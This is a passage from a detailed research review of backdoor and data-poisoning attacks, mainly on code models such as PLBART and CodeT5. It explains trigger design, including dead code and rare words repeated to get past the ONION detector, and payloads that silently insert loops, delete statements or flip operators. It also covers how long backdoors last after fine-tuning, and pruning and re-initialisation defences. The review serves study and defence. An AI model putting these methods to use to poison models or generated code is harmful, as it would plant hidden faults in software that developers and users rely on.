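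Earlier experiments make this explanation plausible. In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020), Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 after adding a small patch to every training picture in the target class. CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36%. Mixup, which averages two whole pictures and so leaves a faint copy of the patch in place, did not reduce it. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) reports that masking out small squares reduced one patch backdoor's success rate from 100% to 28.17%, while mixup reduced it to 68.22%. It concludes that augmentation weakens a backdoor only when the alterations resemble the trigger.

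Still, the augmentation explanation is only a guess for OFA. Retraining the model without augmentation would test it directly, but the poster reports no such run. The triggers also differed in how much of the photograph they changed, since the blended image altered pixels across all of it and the square altered only those in one corner.

*You Are Catching My Attention* seems at first to show the opposite. It compares ResNets with DeiT, a family of vision transformers, and finds the transformers more vulnerable to pasted squares than to blended images. It fine-tunes each model for one pass through the ImageNet photo collection, with 10% of the pictures poisoned. The table gives attack success rates for a 16-by-16-pixel square and for two blending ratios used in training. The ratio in testing was always 0.2.

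| Model | Pasted square | Blended at 0.02 | Blended at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.53% | 94.83% | 99.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.08% | 94.73% | 99.89% |
| DeiT-T | 96.29% | 21.21% | 91.48% |
| DeiT-S | 96.30% | 21.64% | 94.81% |

The proposed explanation is that a vision transformer divides each picture into a grid and calculates how much attention to give each cell, so a square that exactly fills one cell can attract a large share of the attention. Moving the square so that it lay across several cells lowered its success rate on DeiT-T to 91.07%, but made neither ResNet less vulnerable.

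These results are compatible with the poster's. Most of the transformers' resistance to blending disappeared when the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.04, and the OFA experiment used 0.2. At a ratio of 0.02, the pixel in the earlier example would change only from 200 to 197. OFA also passes pictures through part of a ResNet before they reach its transformer, and both ResNets were more vulnerable to blended images. Blended triggers were not always better for the attacker, though. At a ratio of 0.02, the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 69.10% to 58.68%, which a user might notice.

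Much larger models have since shown the same gap as OFA, but wider. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) poisoned about 1% of the fine-tuning data for two vision-language models with seven billion parameters each. When the payload was a fixed refusal to answer, a pasted patch triggered it 0% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.2% on Qwen2.5-VL. A blended image triggered it 97.3% and 64.3% of the time, respectively, and text triggers worked at least 99.9% of the time on both. Testing only pasted patches would have missed that poisoning LLaVA's data at this rate can produce a backdoor triggered by images.

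## June 2023: how several backdoors were built into one code model

Researchers began planting backdoors in code models in 2020, mostly by poisoning the data for a single task. In *Multi-target Backdoor Attacks for Code Pre-trained Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead put several backdoors into each of two published code models before any user had fine-tuned them. The backdoors targeted tasks ranging from finding defects to writing programs. The team then fine-tuned the models on clean data, the step missing from the OFA poster. Several parts of their design come from the earlier single-task attacks.

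### Backdoors for a single task

In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked code completion models, which suggest how to continue the line a programmer is typing. They tested a model with the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and a copy of Pythia, a smaller network that Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor.

The attacker in this scenario has no access to the programmer's files, so the trigger must be something programmers already write. Schuster and colleagues chose points where a programmer makes a security decision, such as selecting an encryption mode. One payload made the model suggest ECB, a weak mode that encrypts each block of data separately, so identical blocks still look identical after encryption. After they trained the GPT-2 system further on poisoned files, ECB rose from being the top suggestion in 0% of cases to 100%.

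The researchers could also limit the attack to one software project. Many projects have some text, such as the name of a module, that appears in most of their files and almost nowhere else. They trained the model to suggest ECB after such text and a secure mode everywhere else. In one experiment, ECB became the top suggestion 73% of the time in the targeted project and almost never in others. In a separate case study, the model's average confidence in ECB outside the targeted project fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, so someone who tested it on other code would have found it slightly safer than the original.

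Schuster and colleagues tested both weight poisoning and data poisoning. In data poisoning, an attacker adds files to public repositories and hopes that a developer trains a model on them. Developers often choose repositories by their number of stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. About 600 stars were enough to put a Python project among the top 5,000, and some online services claim to sell stars. Weight poisoning requires access to the model file, but it may be harder to trace. Software teams usually review every change to their code and record who made it, but they seldom keep such records for weights.

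These experiments used the poisoned models without any later fine-tuning by a user. They show that an attacker can plant insecure suggestions, but not whether the suggestions would survive more training.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, introduced dead code as a trigger and described a backdoor as a pair of operations. The trigger operation *t* changes an input *x* into *t*(*x*), for example by adding a line of dead code. The target operation *r* changes the correct output *y* into the output that the attacker wants. For a model *F*, the attack succeeds when

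*F*(*t*(*x*)) = *r*(*y*).

The payload is fixed if *r* gives the same result for every *y*, as when a malware detector labels every triggered program as safe. If *r* depends on *y*, the payload is an edited version of the correct answer.

They compared the two kinds of payload on a task in which a model reads the body of a function and predicts its name. The fixed payload was a name chosen in advance, and the edit put the word "new" in front of the name the model would otherwise have predicted. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the fixed payload succeeded 93.6% to 99.9% of the time. The edit succeeded at most 69.8% of the time, even with 10% of the data poisoned, and less than 19% of the time on Python code. An edit is harder for the model, which has to react to the trigger and still work out the ordinary answer. The payloads that Li, Liu and colleagues later designed for generated code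 are all edits.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi also generated the dead code at random from a small set of rules, so the poisoned programs contained many different statements of the same general kind. These triggers worked almost as well as a single fixed statement.

Li, Li and colleagues (2022) described the third of these attacks, CodePoisoner, in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*. They poisoned 2% of the data for three tasks: finding defects, recognising when two pieces of code do the same thing, and repairing faulty code. Their triggers were renamed variables or functions, numbers rewritten as small calculations, dead code, and snippets written by a language model. The attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time on average. The models included CodeBERT, a pre-trained encoder for code. The researchers poisoned the data used to fine-tune it and did not alter the published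 checkpoint.

CodePoisoner's success rate counts only programs that the poisoned model did not already assign to the target class. This removes one source of inflation, but a trigger can also change a clean model's answers. The results list a rate of exactly 0% for every clean model, which is surprising for defect detectors that are right only 60% to 63% of the time. Such a detector probably scores many programs close to its decision threshold, so an extra statement should change its answer for at least a few of them. The zeros may therefore have been assumed rather than measured. The attack's success rates are so high that a base rate of a few per cent would not alter the conclusion.

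### Why a rare word can break a program

Kurita and colleagues used rare words as triggers in text. A meaningless word in a film review looks like a typing error, and people can still read the review. But a stray word in code can stop the program from running. For example, inserting one after `price` in the line `total = price + tax` breaks the language's grammar.

CodePoisoner tests this problem directly. The researchers checked 500 programs for each kind of trigger with a parser, a tool that reads code according to the grammar of its language. Every program with one of their own triggers passed, and every program with a randomly inserted rare word failed. They call the programs that passed "compilable", although a grammatical program can still fail to compile. CodeBERT could learn the rare-word trigger, which had a success rate of 72.3% for finding defects and 94.96% for repair. But anyone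 who parsed the training data would have found all the programs poisoned with it.

An attacker could hide a rare word in a comment, a note for human readers that does not affect the program. This would not work on systems such as Pythia, which discard comments before processing the code.

Dead code is valid syntax, but a person may notice it. Ten computer science students had about 30 seconds to rate how natural each CodePoisoner sample looked. Ordinary programs scored 0.85, programs with a renamed variable or function 0.84, programs with dead code 0.75 and programs with a rare word 0.54. Renaming was the least noticeable trigger, but Li, Liu and colleagues rejected it because a defender can easily remove it by giving all variables standard names before the code reaches the model.

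Compilers, which turn source code into a form that a computer can run, often delete dead code. This could remove the trigger too, but only if the compiler recognises the code as dead. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi give the example of a statement that runs only if the sine of some number is less than −2. A sine is never below −1, so the statement never runs. Clang, a widely used compiler, did not detect this even at its highest optimisation setting, and neither did JBMC, a tool for proving facts about Java programs. Li, Liu and colleagues used conditions of the same general kind.

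### Seven triggers in one checkpoint

Li, Liu and colleagues attacked PLBART and CodeT5, two encoder-decoder models. Users can fine-tune either model to classify code or to write it, and the attacker does not know which task a user will choose. Earlier attacks, which used fixed output vectors to mislead a classifier, would not be enough here because a model that writes code has no classifier.

Li and colleagues therefore gave different triggers to different kinds of task, seven in total:

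| User's task | Triggers | Payloads |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying code | Two dead-code statements | A fixed output vector for each trigger |
| Turning code into other code, such as translation or repair | Three dead-code statements | Insert a statement, delete a statement, or change an operator |
| Turning a written description into code | Two rare words | Insert a statement, or change operators |

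The rare words suit the last kind of task because its input is ordinary prose. The attacker repeats the trigger word several times in the description to get past ONION, a detector that deletes one word at a time and checks whether the text becomes more natural without it. Deleting one copy of the trigger makes less difference if other copies remain.

All seven triggers are present in the checkpoint from the start, and the attacker chooses one after finding out what the user's application does.

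### Training the model to make edits

PLBART learned partly through denoising, in which a program hides parts of a piece of code and the model has to write out the complete original. The model learns how code fits together without human labels. Li and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens and trained the model on two versions of the task.

In the clean version, the correct output was the original code. In the poisoned version, they also inserted a trigger and changed the output that the model had to produce. Suppose that the code consists of the statements *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and *c*₄, and that the attacker places the trigger *t* before the third:

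*c*₁, *c*₂, *t*, *c*₃, *c*₄.

The required output then depends on which of the three triggers *t* is:

- for insertion, *c*₁, *c*₂, *b*, *c*₃, *c*₄, where *b* is a fixed piece of faulty code;
- for deletion, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₄;
- for an operator change, *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃*, *c*₄, where *c*₃* is the third statement with its operator replaced.

The trigger's position determines which statement the model attacks. None of the required outputs contains the trigger, so the model also learns to leave it out. Someone who reads only the generated code will see the fault but not the trigger that caused it.

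The faulty code in the insertion attack was an endless loop, which would make a program hang. An operator change replaces a symbol with a related one, such as plus with minus or "equal to" with "not equal to". It can be much harder to notice. For example, a developer might ask a fine-tuned model to translate this Java function into another language:

```
boolean canVote(int age) {
    return age >= 18;
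}
```

The function returns "true" for anyone aged 18 or over. If the operator trigger is in front of the `return` statement, a successful attack produces a translation in which that statement reads:

```
return age > 18;
```

The two versions differ only at age 18, where the original gives "true" and the altered version gives "false", so a test that tries only the ages 10 and 40 would pass. If the original statement had been `age == 18`, the attack would have changed it to `age != 18`, which gives the wrong answer for every age, so almost any test would reveal the fault. How easily tests detect the payload therefore depends on the statement it alters.

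Denoising does not teach the model to translate Java into C# or to repair a fault, so the attack relies on the model learning a general rule. The model must learn to edit the statement that follows the trigger, and still do so when fine-tuning changes what the rest of the output should look like. This is more plausible for translation and repair than for many other tasks, because in both the output follows the input closely, often statement by statement.

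### From descriptions to code

A written description has no code statements for a trigger to point at, so Li and colleagues added a second kind of training. They used pairs of code and explanatory comments to train the model to write the code from the comment and the comment from the code. They poisoned only the code-writing task, by adding a rare word to the comment and changing the code the model had to write.

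One trigger word makes the model insert the faulty snippet at a random place in its output, and the other makes it change every operator that has a counterpart. The attacker thus has less control than with dead code, which singles out one statement. Changing every operator is also more conspicuous, because a long function would probably fail in several ways at once. There is no deletion trigger for descriptions. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but a randomly missing statement might be hard to tell from an ordinary model mistake, which would make the attack difficult to learn and to measure.

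For both kinds of generation, the attacker knows the payload in advance. Each trigger is meant to produce the same edit, whatever application the user builds, although the attack may fail in practice.

### Fixed vectors for classification

For classification, Li and colleagues adapted the fixed output vectors of Shen and colleagues. PLBART and CodeT5 produce their output from left to right, so only the end-of-sequence token comes after all the others. Users can train a classifier on this token's vector, which the attack controls.

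As in the earlier attack, training keeps the altered model's vectors for ordinary inputs close to those from a frozen copy of the clean model. It does this by reducing the average squared difference between the two sets of vectors.

To obtain several vectors that lie far apart, the attacker divides the entries into blocks and fills each block with either 1 or −1. With *m* blocks, there are two choices for each, which gives 2*ᵐ* vectors. A vector with eight entries and two blocks has four possibilities:

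| Vector | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| C | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| D | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

Three blocks would give eight different vectors, but eight entries can't be divided evenly into three blocks. The real models' vectors have 768 entries, enough for far more triggers than an attacker is likely to need. Li and colleagues used only two vectors, one filled with 1 and the other with −1, because both of their classification tasks had two labels.

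### Whether the attacker can predict the label

The attacker chooses the vectors, but the user's training determines which label each one gets. A simple two-label classifier multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. It might output "flawed" if the total is above zero and "safe" if it is below.

Since every entry in a block is the same, only the sum of the weights in that block matters. Suppose that one user's classifier has weights that add up to 0.5 in the first block and 0.1 in the second, with a constant of 0.1. Vector A scores 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7. For a second user, the weights in the first block add up to −0.5 and everything else is the same, so vector A scores −0.3. The full results are:

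| Vector | First user's score | First user's label | Second user's score | Second user's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | Flawed | −0.3 | Safe |
| B | 0.5 | Flawed | −0.5 | Safe |
| C | −0.3 | Safe | 0.7 | Flawed |
| D | −0.5 | Safe | 0.5 | Flawed |

The checkpoint is the same in both cases, yet every trigger gives the opposite label. Shen and colleagues explain that the classifier depends on the user's data, its random starting values and the course of the fine-tuning. Even two users with identical data could end up with different classifiers. Li and colleagues call one of their classification triggers "True" and the other "False", but the attacker's training does not tie any vector to a label.

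The attacker can still try each trigger on the finished application, as in Shen's attack. This would take only a few queries on a public defect-checking service, but it would be harder on a company's internal tool if the attacker never sees its answers.

*UOR* (2023), a paper on backdoors in language models, notes that several different vectors can cover several labels but are not guaranteed to. If the first user's constant were 0.9 instead of 0.1, all four scores would be above zero and every trigger would give the label "flawed", so the backdoor would be useless to an attacker who wanted faulty code to pass as safe.

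The user can also avoid this part of the attack by accident. Some people fine-tune an encoder-decoder model to write the label as a word, much as OFA does, instead of adding a classifier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their classification backdoor has no effect in that case, because the application never uses the vector that the attack controls.

### What the attacker controls

Li and colleagues planted their backdoors by continuing to train the clean weights that the developers of PLBART and CodeT5 had released. They describe this as planting backdoors during pre-training, although they did not train either model from scratch. The extra training took about 60 hours for PLBART and 100 hours for CodeT5 on a server with four graphics processors. This is far less computation than building a competitive code model requires, so a fairly small group could carry out the attack. The group would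 still have to persuade people to download its copy instead of the original.

Half the examples in each kind of training were poisoned, compared with 2% in CodePoisoner. Someone who only adds files to public repositories could not supply half of a large training set, or add the extra condition that fixes the output vectors. This is therefore weight poisoning by someone who runs the training and publishes the resulting model. The experiment does not show whether poisoned files on GitHub could produce similar backdoors in a model that an honest developer trains.

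Weight poisoning also evades the defences proposed with the earlier attacks, which search the training data for poisoned examples. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found that these examples often stand out in a model's internal vectors. In several of their tests, a developer could identify nearly all of them, delete them and train a clean model. CodePoisoner came with a detector that also searches the training data. But someone who downloads a poisoned checkpoint has only their own fine-tuning data, which contains no poisoned examples.

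The attacker still has to get the trigger to the finished application. With a defect detector, the attacker can submit their own faulty code with the trigger in it. With translation or repair, doing so would only give them a bad copy of their own code. To harm someone else, they have to get the trigger into code that another person will feed to the model, perhaps by contributing it to a shared project. Schuster's attack on code completion doesn't require this, because programmers produce the trigger themselves as they work. Li and colleagues concede that their attack is less harmful than ones built for a specific situation, and that people can find the resulting faults by checking the generated code.

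## What the multi-target code experiments found

Li and colleagues built two checkpoints with seven triggers each. To test whether the backdoors would survive a user's fine-tuning, they fine-tuned both checkpoints on clean data for five tasks, and did the same with the original PLBART and CodeT5 for comparison. Two of the tasks are classification tasks, in which the model finds defects in C functions or decides whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing (clone detection). In the other three, the model translates functions between Java and C#, repairs faulty Java functions, or writes Java from a description.

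The experiments used seven datasets, including one for each direction of translation, one for repairing short functions and one for repairing longer ones. Most of the data came from *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a public collection of tests for code models. In its repair data, variable and method names have been replaced with standard ones. Li and colleagues' attack targets ordinary source code, so they used the original versions of these functions from *An Empirical Study on Learning Bug-Fixing Patches in the Wild* (Tufano, Watson and colleagues, 2018).

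The fine-tuning sets were fairly small. *CodeXGLUE* has 10,300 pairs of functions for training a translator, and the largest sets in these experiments had 100,000 examples. Shen and colleagues' text backdoors began to weaken only at around 128,000 examples, more than any of these tests used.

### Performance without a trigger

The backdoored models did about as well as the clean ones on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues scored generated code by exact match, the share of outputs identical to a reference answer, and by BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of tokens an output shares with the reference. Across all tasks and scores, the largest drop was 1.03 percentage points, in PLBART's exact match when it wrote Java from descriptions.

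Several scores were higher with the backdoor. For example, the backdoored CodeT5 translated 66.70% of Java functions exactly as in the reference, compared with 65.90% for the clean model, a difference of eight functions in a test set of 1,000. Only one figure is reported for each setting, with no range over repeated runs, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

The defect detection scores are weaker evidence because the models were poor at this task even without a backdoor. CodeT5's accuracy was 64.67% when clean and 64.43% when backdoored. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) reports that 45.6% of the functions in this dataset are labelled vulnerable, so labelling every function safe would give 54.4% accuracy. Many of the labels are also wrong. For *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), three annotators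 checked functions labelled vulnerable and found, by majority vote, that only 24% of the labels were correct. A backdoor could therefore damage a model's ability to find real defects without changing this score much.

Clone detection has a similar problem. Its score, F1, combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true clones that the model finds. CodeT5 scored 97.08 when clean and 96.75 when backdoored. The data came from BigCloneBench, where nearly all the labelled pairs are true clones. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) calculates that answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 98.4 on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues used a filtered version that may have a different balance of clones and non-clones, so it is hard to tell how much skill a score of 97 represents.

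The translation scores are more convincing. A model whose training had seriously damaged it could not reproduce two-thirds of the functions token for token.

### Both classification triggers worked

The experiments included eight classification tests, one for each combination of model, task and target label. The triggers succeeded between 97.97% and 100% of the time. On defect detection, for example, PLBART's two triggers had success rates of 99.49% and 100%.

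Li and colleagues do not report base rates, but using two triggers with opposite targets largely makes up for this. If neither trigger affects a clean model, its base rates for "flawed" and "safe" add up to 100%, because it gives every program one of those two labels. PLBART's two success rates add up to 199.49%. A clean model could come close to this only if one line of dead code made it label nearly every program flawed and another made it label nearly every program safe, which is very unlikely.

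The proportions in the defect dataset also allow a rough estimate of how often a single trigger changed the model's prediction. CodeT5's trigger for "safe" succeeded 98.74% of the time. If a clean model called 54.4% of the programs safe, matching the share labeled safe in the dataset, the earlier formula gives (98.74 − 54.4)/(100 − 54.4), so the trigger changed about 97% of the predictions that would not otherwise have been "safe".

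These results also show that the attack's two output vectors fell on opposite sides of the boundary in all four fine-tuned classifiers, so an attacker who planted these triggers could have gotten either label. But the experiments covered only four classifiers, each with two labels. Shen and colleagues' triggers had missed some of the labels in a nine-label task, and these experiments don't show how well the method would cover a code task with many labels, such as sorting programs by type of flaw.

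These rates don't apply when users have the model write the label as text, because the classification triggers are then useless. CodeT5's developers used this method for defect detection.

### Two ways to count a successful edit

For generated code, Li and colleagues could not simply measure how far the scores fell when they added a trigger. A lower score might mean that the model had produced the payload, but it might also mean that the model had written some unrelated mistake. They therefore counted successful attacks in two ways:

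- Statement-level success means that the model made the intended edit: it inserted the faulty code, left out the chosen statement or changed the operator. Mistakes elsewhere in the function don't matter.
- Function-level success means that the model made the edit and also wrote the rest of the function exactly as in the reference.

One of their repair examples passes the stricter test. A Java function is supposed to report whether something is full, but it compares `count` with `size` when it should compare `count + 1`. In slightly simplified form, the faulty line and the correct repair are:

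```
return count >= size;
return (count + 1) >= size;
```

With the operator trigger in the input, the backdoored PLBART wrote:

```
return (count + 1) > size;
```

The model added the missing 1 but also changed the operator from `>=` to `>`. For whole numbers, `count + 1 > size` is equivalent to the original `count >= size`, so the payload cancelled the repair. A developer would still see that the model had changed the right part of the line.

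The table gives the results for all the tasks in which the models wrote code. In the last three columns, the first number is statement-level success and the second is function-level success. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Model | Exact match without trigger | Insertion | Deletion | Operator change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | PLBART | 64.60 | 94.10 / 54.70 | 61.29 / 19.62 | 64.67 / 39.78 |
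| Java to C# | CodeT5 | 66.70 | 96.20 / 55.20 | 87.11 / 31.92 | 66.49 / 40.54 |
| C# to Java | PLBART | 65.20 | 96.30 / 59.40 | 53.75 / 20.24 | 61.52 / 37.84 |
| C# to Java | CodeT5 | 66.00 | 99.80 / 61.30 | 57.83 / 33.94 | 59.55 / 38.20 |
| Repair, short functions | PLBART | 19.50 | 69.13 / 10.66 | 72.61 / 9.03 | 36.77 / 9.74 |
| Repair, short functions | CodeT5 | 20.40 | 66.24 / 9.90 | 80.10 / 18.51 | 38.08 / 8.22 |
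| Repair, longer functions | PLBART | 6.32 | 92.70 / 4.68 | 73.41 / 6.10 | 62.59 / 5.75 |
| Repair, longer functions | CodeT5 | 6.62 | 64.31 / 3.57 | 86.45 / 5.04 | 66.56 / 6.15 |
| Description to Java | PLBART | 19.85 | 80.45 / 13.05 | not tested | 12.75 / 5.37 |
| Description to Java | CodeT5 | 21.15 | 83.75 / 11.70 | not tested | 14.10 / 6.04 |

Statement-level success ranged from 12.75% to 99.80%, and function-level success from 3.57% to 61.30%.

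### Why function-level success depends on ordinary ability

Function-level success requires the model to produce the payload and get the rest of the function right. A model that usually makes mistakes in a task will also make them when a trigger is present, so its exact-match score without a trigger is a rough upper limit on function-level success. When translating Java into C#, CodeT5 matched the reference 66.70% of the time without a trigger. With the insertion trigger, it wrote the faulty code and got everything else right 55.20% of the time, which is about 83% of that limit.

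On longer repairs, PLBART inserted the faulty code 92.70% of the time when triggered, but its function-level success rate was only 4.68%. The low rate mostly reflects how bad the model was at repairing longer functions. Without a trigger, it repaired only 6.32% of them exactly as the developer had, and 4.68% is about 74% of that figure.

Exact match is also a strict measure of repair, because it accepts only the fix that the original developer chose. Tufano and colleagues reported that their model predicted the developer's fix in 9% to 50% of cases, depending on how many attempts it could make. Some of the other attempts may also have been good repairs. Function-level success has the same bias, so it probably underestimates how often a backdoored model writes a function that works apart from the payload.

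Which measure matters more depends on what the developer does with the code. They will probably rewrite or discard a translation full of mistakes, which may also remove the payload. A translation that is right except for one operator is much more likely to end up in a product. A better code model could therefore make the same backdoor more dangerous, if the backdoor survives in it equally well.

### Differences between the payloads

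Deletion fits this pattern less well. If making the edit and getting the rest of the function right were independent, CodeT5's function-level success rate for deletion when translating into C# would have been about 58% (87.11% of 66.70%), but it was 31.92%. For insertion, the same calculation gives 64%, much closer to the actual 55.20%.

One possible reason is that a model can easily leave out a statement by accident. It may garble the chosen statement or skip it along with neighbouring lines. Some such errors may have counted as statement-level successes even though the backdoor did not cause them. Running the clean models on the same triggered inputs would have shown how many, but Li and colleagues do not report this comparison. Accidental successes are much less of a problem for insertion, because the payload is so specific. They are also fairly unlikely for function-level deletion, because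 the output has to match the reference except for the missing statement.

A successful deletion can be hard to spot. In one example, a C# method swaps two pairs of values, and the Java translation omits one assignment. The Java code still runs, but one value is never moved.

The attack was weakest when the model had to change operators in code it generated from a description. Even statement-level success was only 12.75% for PLBART and 14.10% for CodeT5. In translation, the input contains the original operator, and the model only has to replace it with its counterpart. A description contains no operators, so the model first has to infer which ones the program needs, and it may have to change several of them.

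Li and colleagues note that success rates were generally higher for CodeT5, and they attribute this to its larger size, which they say makes it better at writing the code that the payload requires. CodeT5 did have the higher statement-level rate in 11 of the 14 comparisons. But the biggest gap in insertion rates favored PLBART, which inserted the faulty code 92.70% of the time on longer repairs, compared with 64.31% for CodeT5. The two models also differ in their original training data, so size is just one possible explanation.

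### Several triggers in one program

The researchers also put all three code triggers into the same input, each in front of a different statement, and tested PLBART. An output counted as a function-level success only if it contained all three edits and no other mistakes. The success rate was 16.31% for translating Java into C# and 18.99% for C# into Java. These rates are only slightly below the 19.62% and 20.24% for deletion alone, so deletion seems to be the main obstacle to making all three edits. On repair, the rates were 5.80% for short functions and 1.05% for longer ones. The rate was 3.36% when PLBART wrote Java from a description, a task with only two triggers.

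Surprisingly, the individual edits often became more reliable. Statement-level success rose in 10 of the 14 comparisons, with the largest increase for operator changes in short repairs, from 36.77% to 74.25%. Li and colleagues think that more triggers make an attack more likely to succeed, citing earlier work on text models. But attackers in that work repeated a single trigger, whereas here each trigger called for a different edit. The explanation also does not account for the decreases, such as the fall in insertion success on longer repairs from 92.70% to 66.30%.

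### Two kinds of backdoor in one checkpoint

The two kinds of backdoor training, one for generated code and one for classification, change the same weights, so either could have interfered with the other. To check, the researchers made two more versions of PLBART, each with only one kind, and compared them with the version that had both.

Attacks worked almost as well when a model was backdoored for both code generation and classification as when it was backdoored for only one. For generated code, no statement-level rate changed by more than three percentage points. The largest function-level change was in the insertion attack on Java-to-C# translation, which succeeded 59.30% of the time without the classification backdoor and 54.70% with it. For classification, no rate changed by more than 0.78 points.

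The earlier poster on OFA left open whether one set of weights can hold backdoors for quite different uses. Experiments on PLBART and CodeT5 show that it can, although these models handle fewer kinds of data than OFA does. In each test, though, the user fine-tuned the checkpoint for only one task. If someone fine-tuned it to translate code and then to find defects, the first round might affect the backdoor meant for the second task.

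### How long an insertion backdoor lasted

In the main tests, the learning rate (the step size η from the earlier formula) was 0.00002, and training stopped early if the loss on validation examples no longer improved. A user might train for longer or choose another learning rate, so Li and colleagues tried five rates for 30,000 steps each. They used PLBART and the short repairs, and measured the statement-level success of the insertion attack every 500 steps.

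| Learning rate | What happened to the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 0.00002 and 0.00005 | Success fell at first, then settled near 65% |
| 0.0002 | Success was fairly low by the end |
| 0.0005 and 0.001 | Success collapsed within about 1,000 steps |

The two lowest learning rates are the usual ones for pre-trained code models, so many users would not remove this backdoor by training for longer. If the batches contained 16 examples, as in the main tests, 30,000 steps would cover 480,000 examples, or about ten passes through a training set the size of the one *CodeXGLUE* lists for short repairs (46,680 examples).

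Shen and colleagues' text triggers also levelled off on repeated data, but failed when the user had a much larger dataset. Li and colleagues did not test a dataset that large for code, so a company with millions of its own functions might get a different result.

Raising the learning rate removed the backdoor quickly, but it is not clear that a user could do this in practice. The highest rate was 50 times the one in the main tests, and the results do not show how well the model could repair code after training at that rate. Kurita and colleagues had found that raising the learning rate to only 2.5 times its original value made their spam classifier's training break down.

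Later work on language models gives reason to doubt that the same method would survive further fine-tuning in bigger models. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) planted backdoors and then fine-tuned the models on clean data. With a simple attack, persistence was 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and below 5% in a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. With another version of the attack, persistence was up to 91% in a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, but only 4% in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

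The backdoors that lasted in those experiments, reported in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), used trigger tokens chosen so that the gradients of the backdoor and the ordinary task point in similar directions. This is close to Kurita and colleagues' idea of avoiding negative dot products between gradients. The attack on PLBART and CodeT5 has no comparable step. Its backdoors lasted anyway, but PLBART has only about 140 million parameters and CodeT5 about 220 million.

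### Trying to remove the backdoors

Li and colleagues tested two defences on the backdoored PLBART. A user would apply either of them before fine-tuning, without knowing the triggers.

Fine-pruning relies on the idea that a backdoor may use neurons that do little on ordinary inputs. Neurons are the small units whose outputs a network passes from layer to layer. The researchers ran clean data through the model and measured the activity of one set of neurons in the last layer of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the output. They then switched off the least active 50%.

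Pruning weakened most of the attacks but stopped none. When PLBART translated Java into C#, the success rate fell from 94.10% to 87.70% for statement-level insertion, from 61.29% to 57.80% for deletion and from 64.67% to 51.14% for operator changes. The biggest drop in any generation task was for insertion in longer repairs, from 92.70% to 66.32%. The classification triggers mostly stayed at about 90% or higher, although one clone-detection trigger fell from 99.32% to 69.54%. The researchers pruned only one part of one layer, so more extensive pruning might work better.

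Re-initialisation is more drastic. It discards the trained weights in the decoder's last linear layer and in the output layer, which turns the model's internal vectors into tokens. The user's fine-tuning then has to train both layers again from new starting values.

The effects differed sharply between payloads. The figures are statement-level success rates for PLBART:

| Task | Insertion before and after | Deletion before and after | Operator change before and after |
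|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C# | 94.10% → 0% | 61.29% → 69.56% | 64.67% → 0% |
| C# to Java | 96.30% → 0% | 53.75% → 46.57% | 61.52% → 0% |
| Repair, short functions | 69.13% → 0% | 72.61% → 68.14% | 36.77% → 0% |
| Repair, longer functions | 92.70% → 0% | 73.41% → 72.79% | 62.59% → 4.53% |
| Description to Java | 80.45% → 0% | not tested | 12.75% → 0% |

After re-initialisation, insertion and operator changes almost disappeared, while deletion remained. Accidental deletions could account for some of the remaining statement-level successes, but not for the function-level results, where the model still left out the chosen statement and got the rest right. On Java-to-C# translation, the function-level deletion rate was 19.62% before and 20.87% after, and on the other tasks it changed by less than 1.2 points.

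Li and colleagues suspect that the last layers store the extra information needed to write a faulty snippet or a different operator. Replacing those layers would remove that information, and clean fine-tuning data would not restore it. The model doesn't have to write anything new to delete a statement, so the instruction to skip it could be stored in earlier layers, which the defence does not replace. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by looking inside the model or by replacing other layers.

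The classification backdoors survived as well. After re-initialisation, their success rates were 98.62% and 82.91% for defect detection, and 80.42% and 100% for clone detection. That makes sense if the fixed output vector comes mostly from parts of the model that the user kept.

Re-initialisation also considerably reduces performance. Li and colleagues report that exact match fell from 66.70% to 56.90% on Java-to-C# translation, and from 66.00% to 55.90% in the other direction. But the attack success rates come from PLBART, while 66.70% and 66.00% are the scores of the backdoored CodeT5. PLBART started from 64.60% and 65.20%. If the lower figures belong to PLBART, its losses were 7.7 and 9.3 points instead of 9.8 and 10.1. If they belong to CodeT5, the published results don't show how much performance PLBART lost when the researchers tried to remove its backdoors. In either case, the loss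 is substantial and would remove much of the benefit of downloading a trained model.

### Small models, short functions and a conspicuous bug

The functions in these tests are short. *CodeXGLUE* reports that those in the translation data average about 39 tokens in Java and 46 in C#. Even the longer repair set has no function over 100 tokens. In a program of several hundred lines, the model would have to detect a trigger among much more code and keep the edit in the right place. The experiments don't show how well it would do this, or whether the attack would work on decoder-only models, the type behind most programming assistants.

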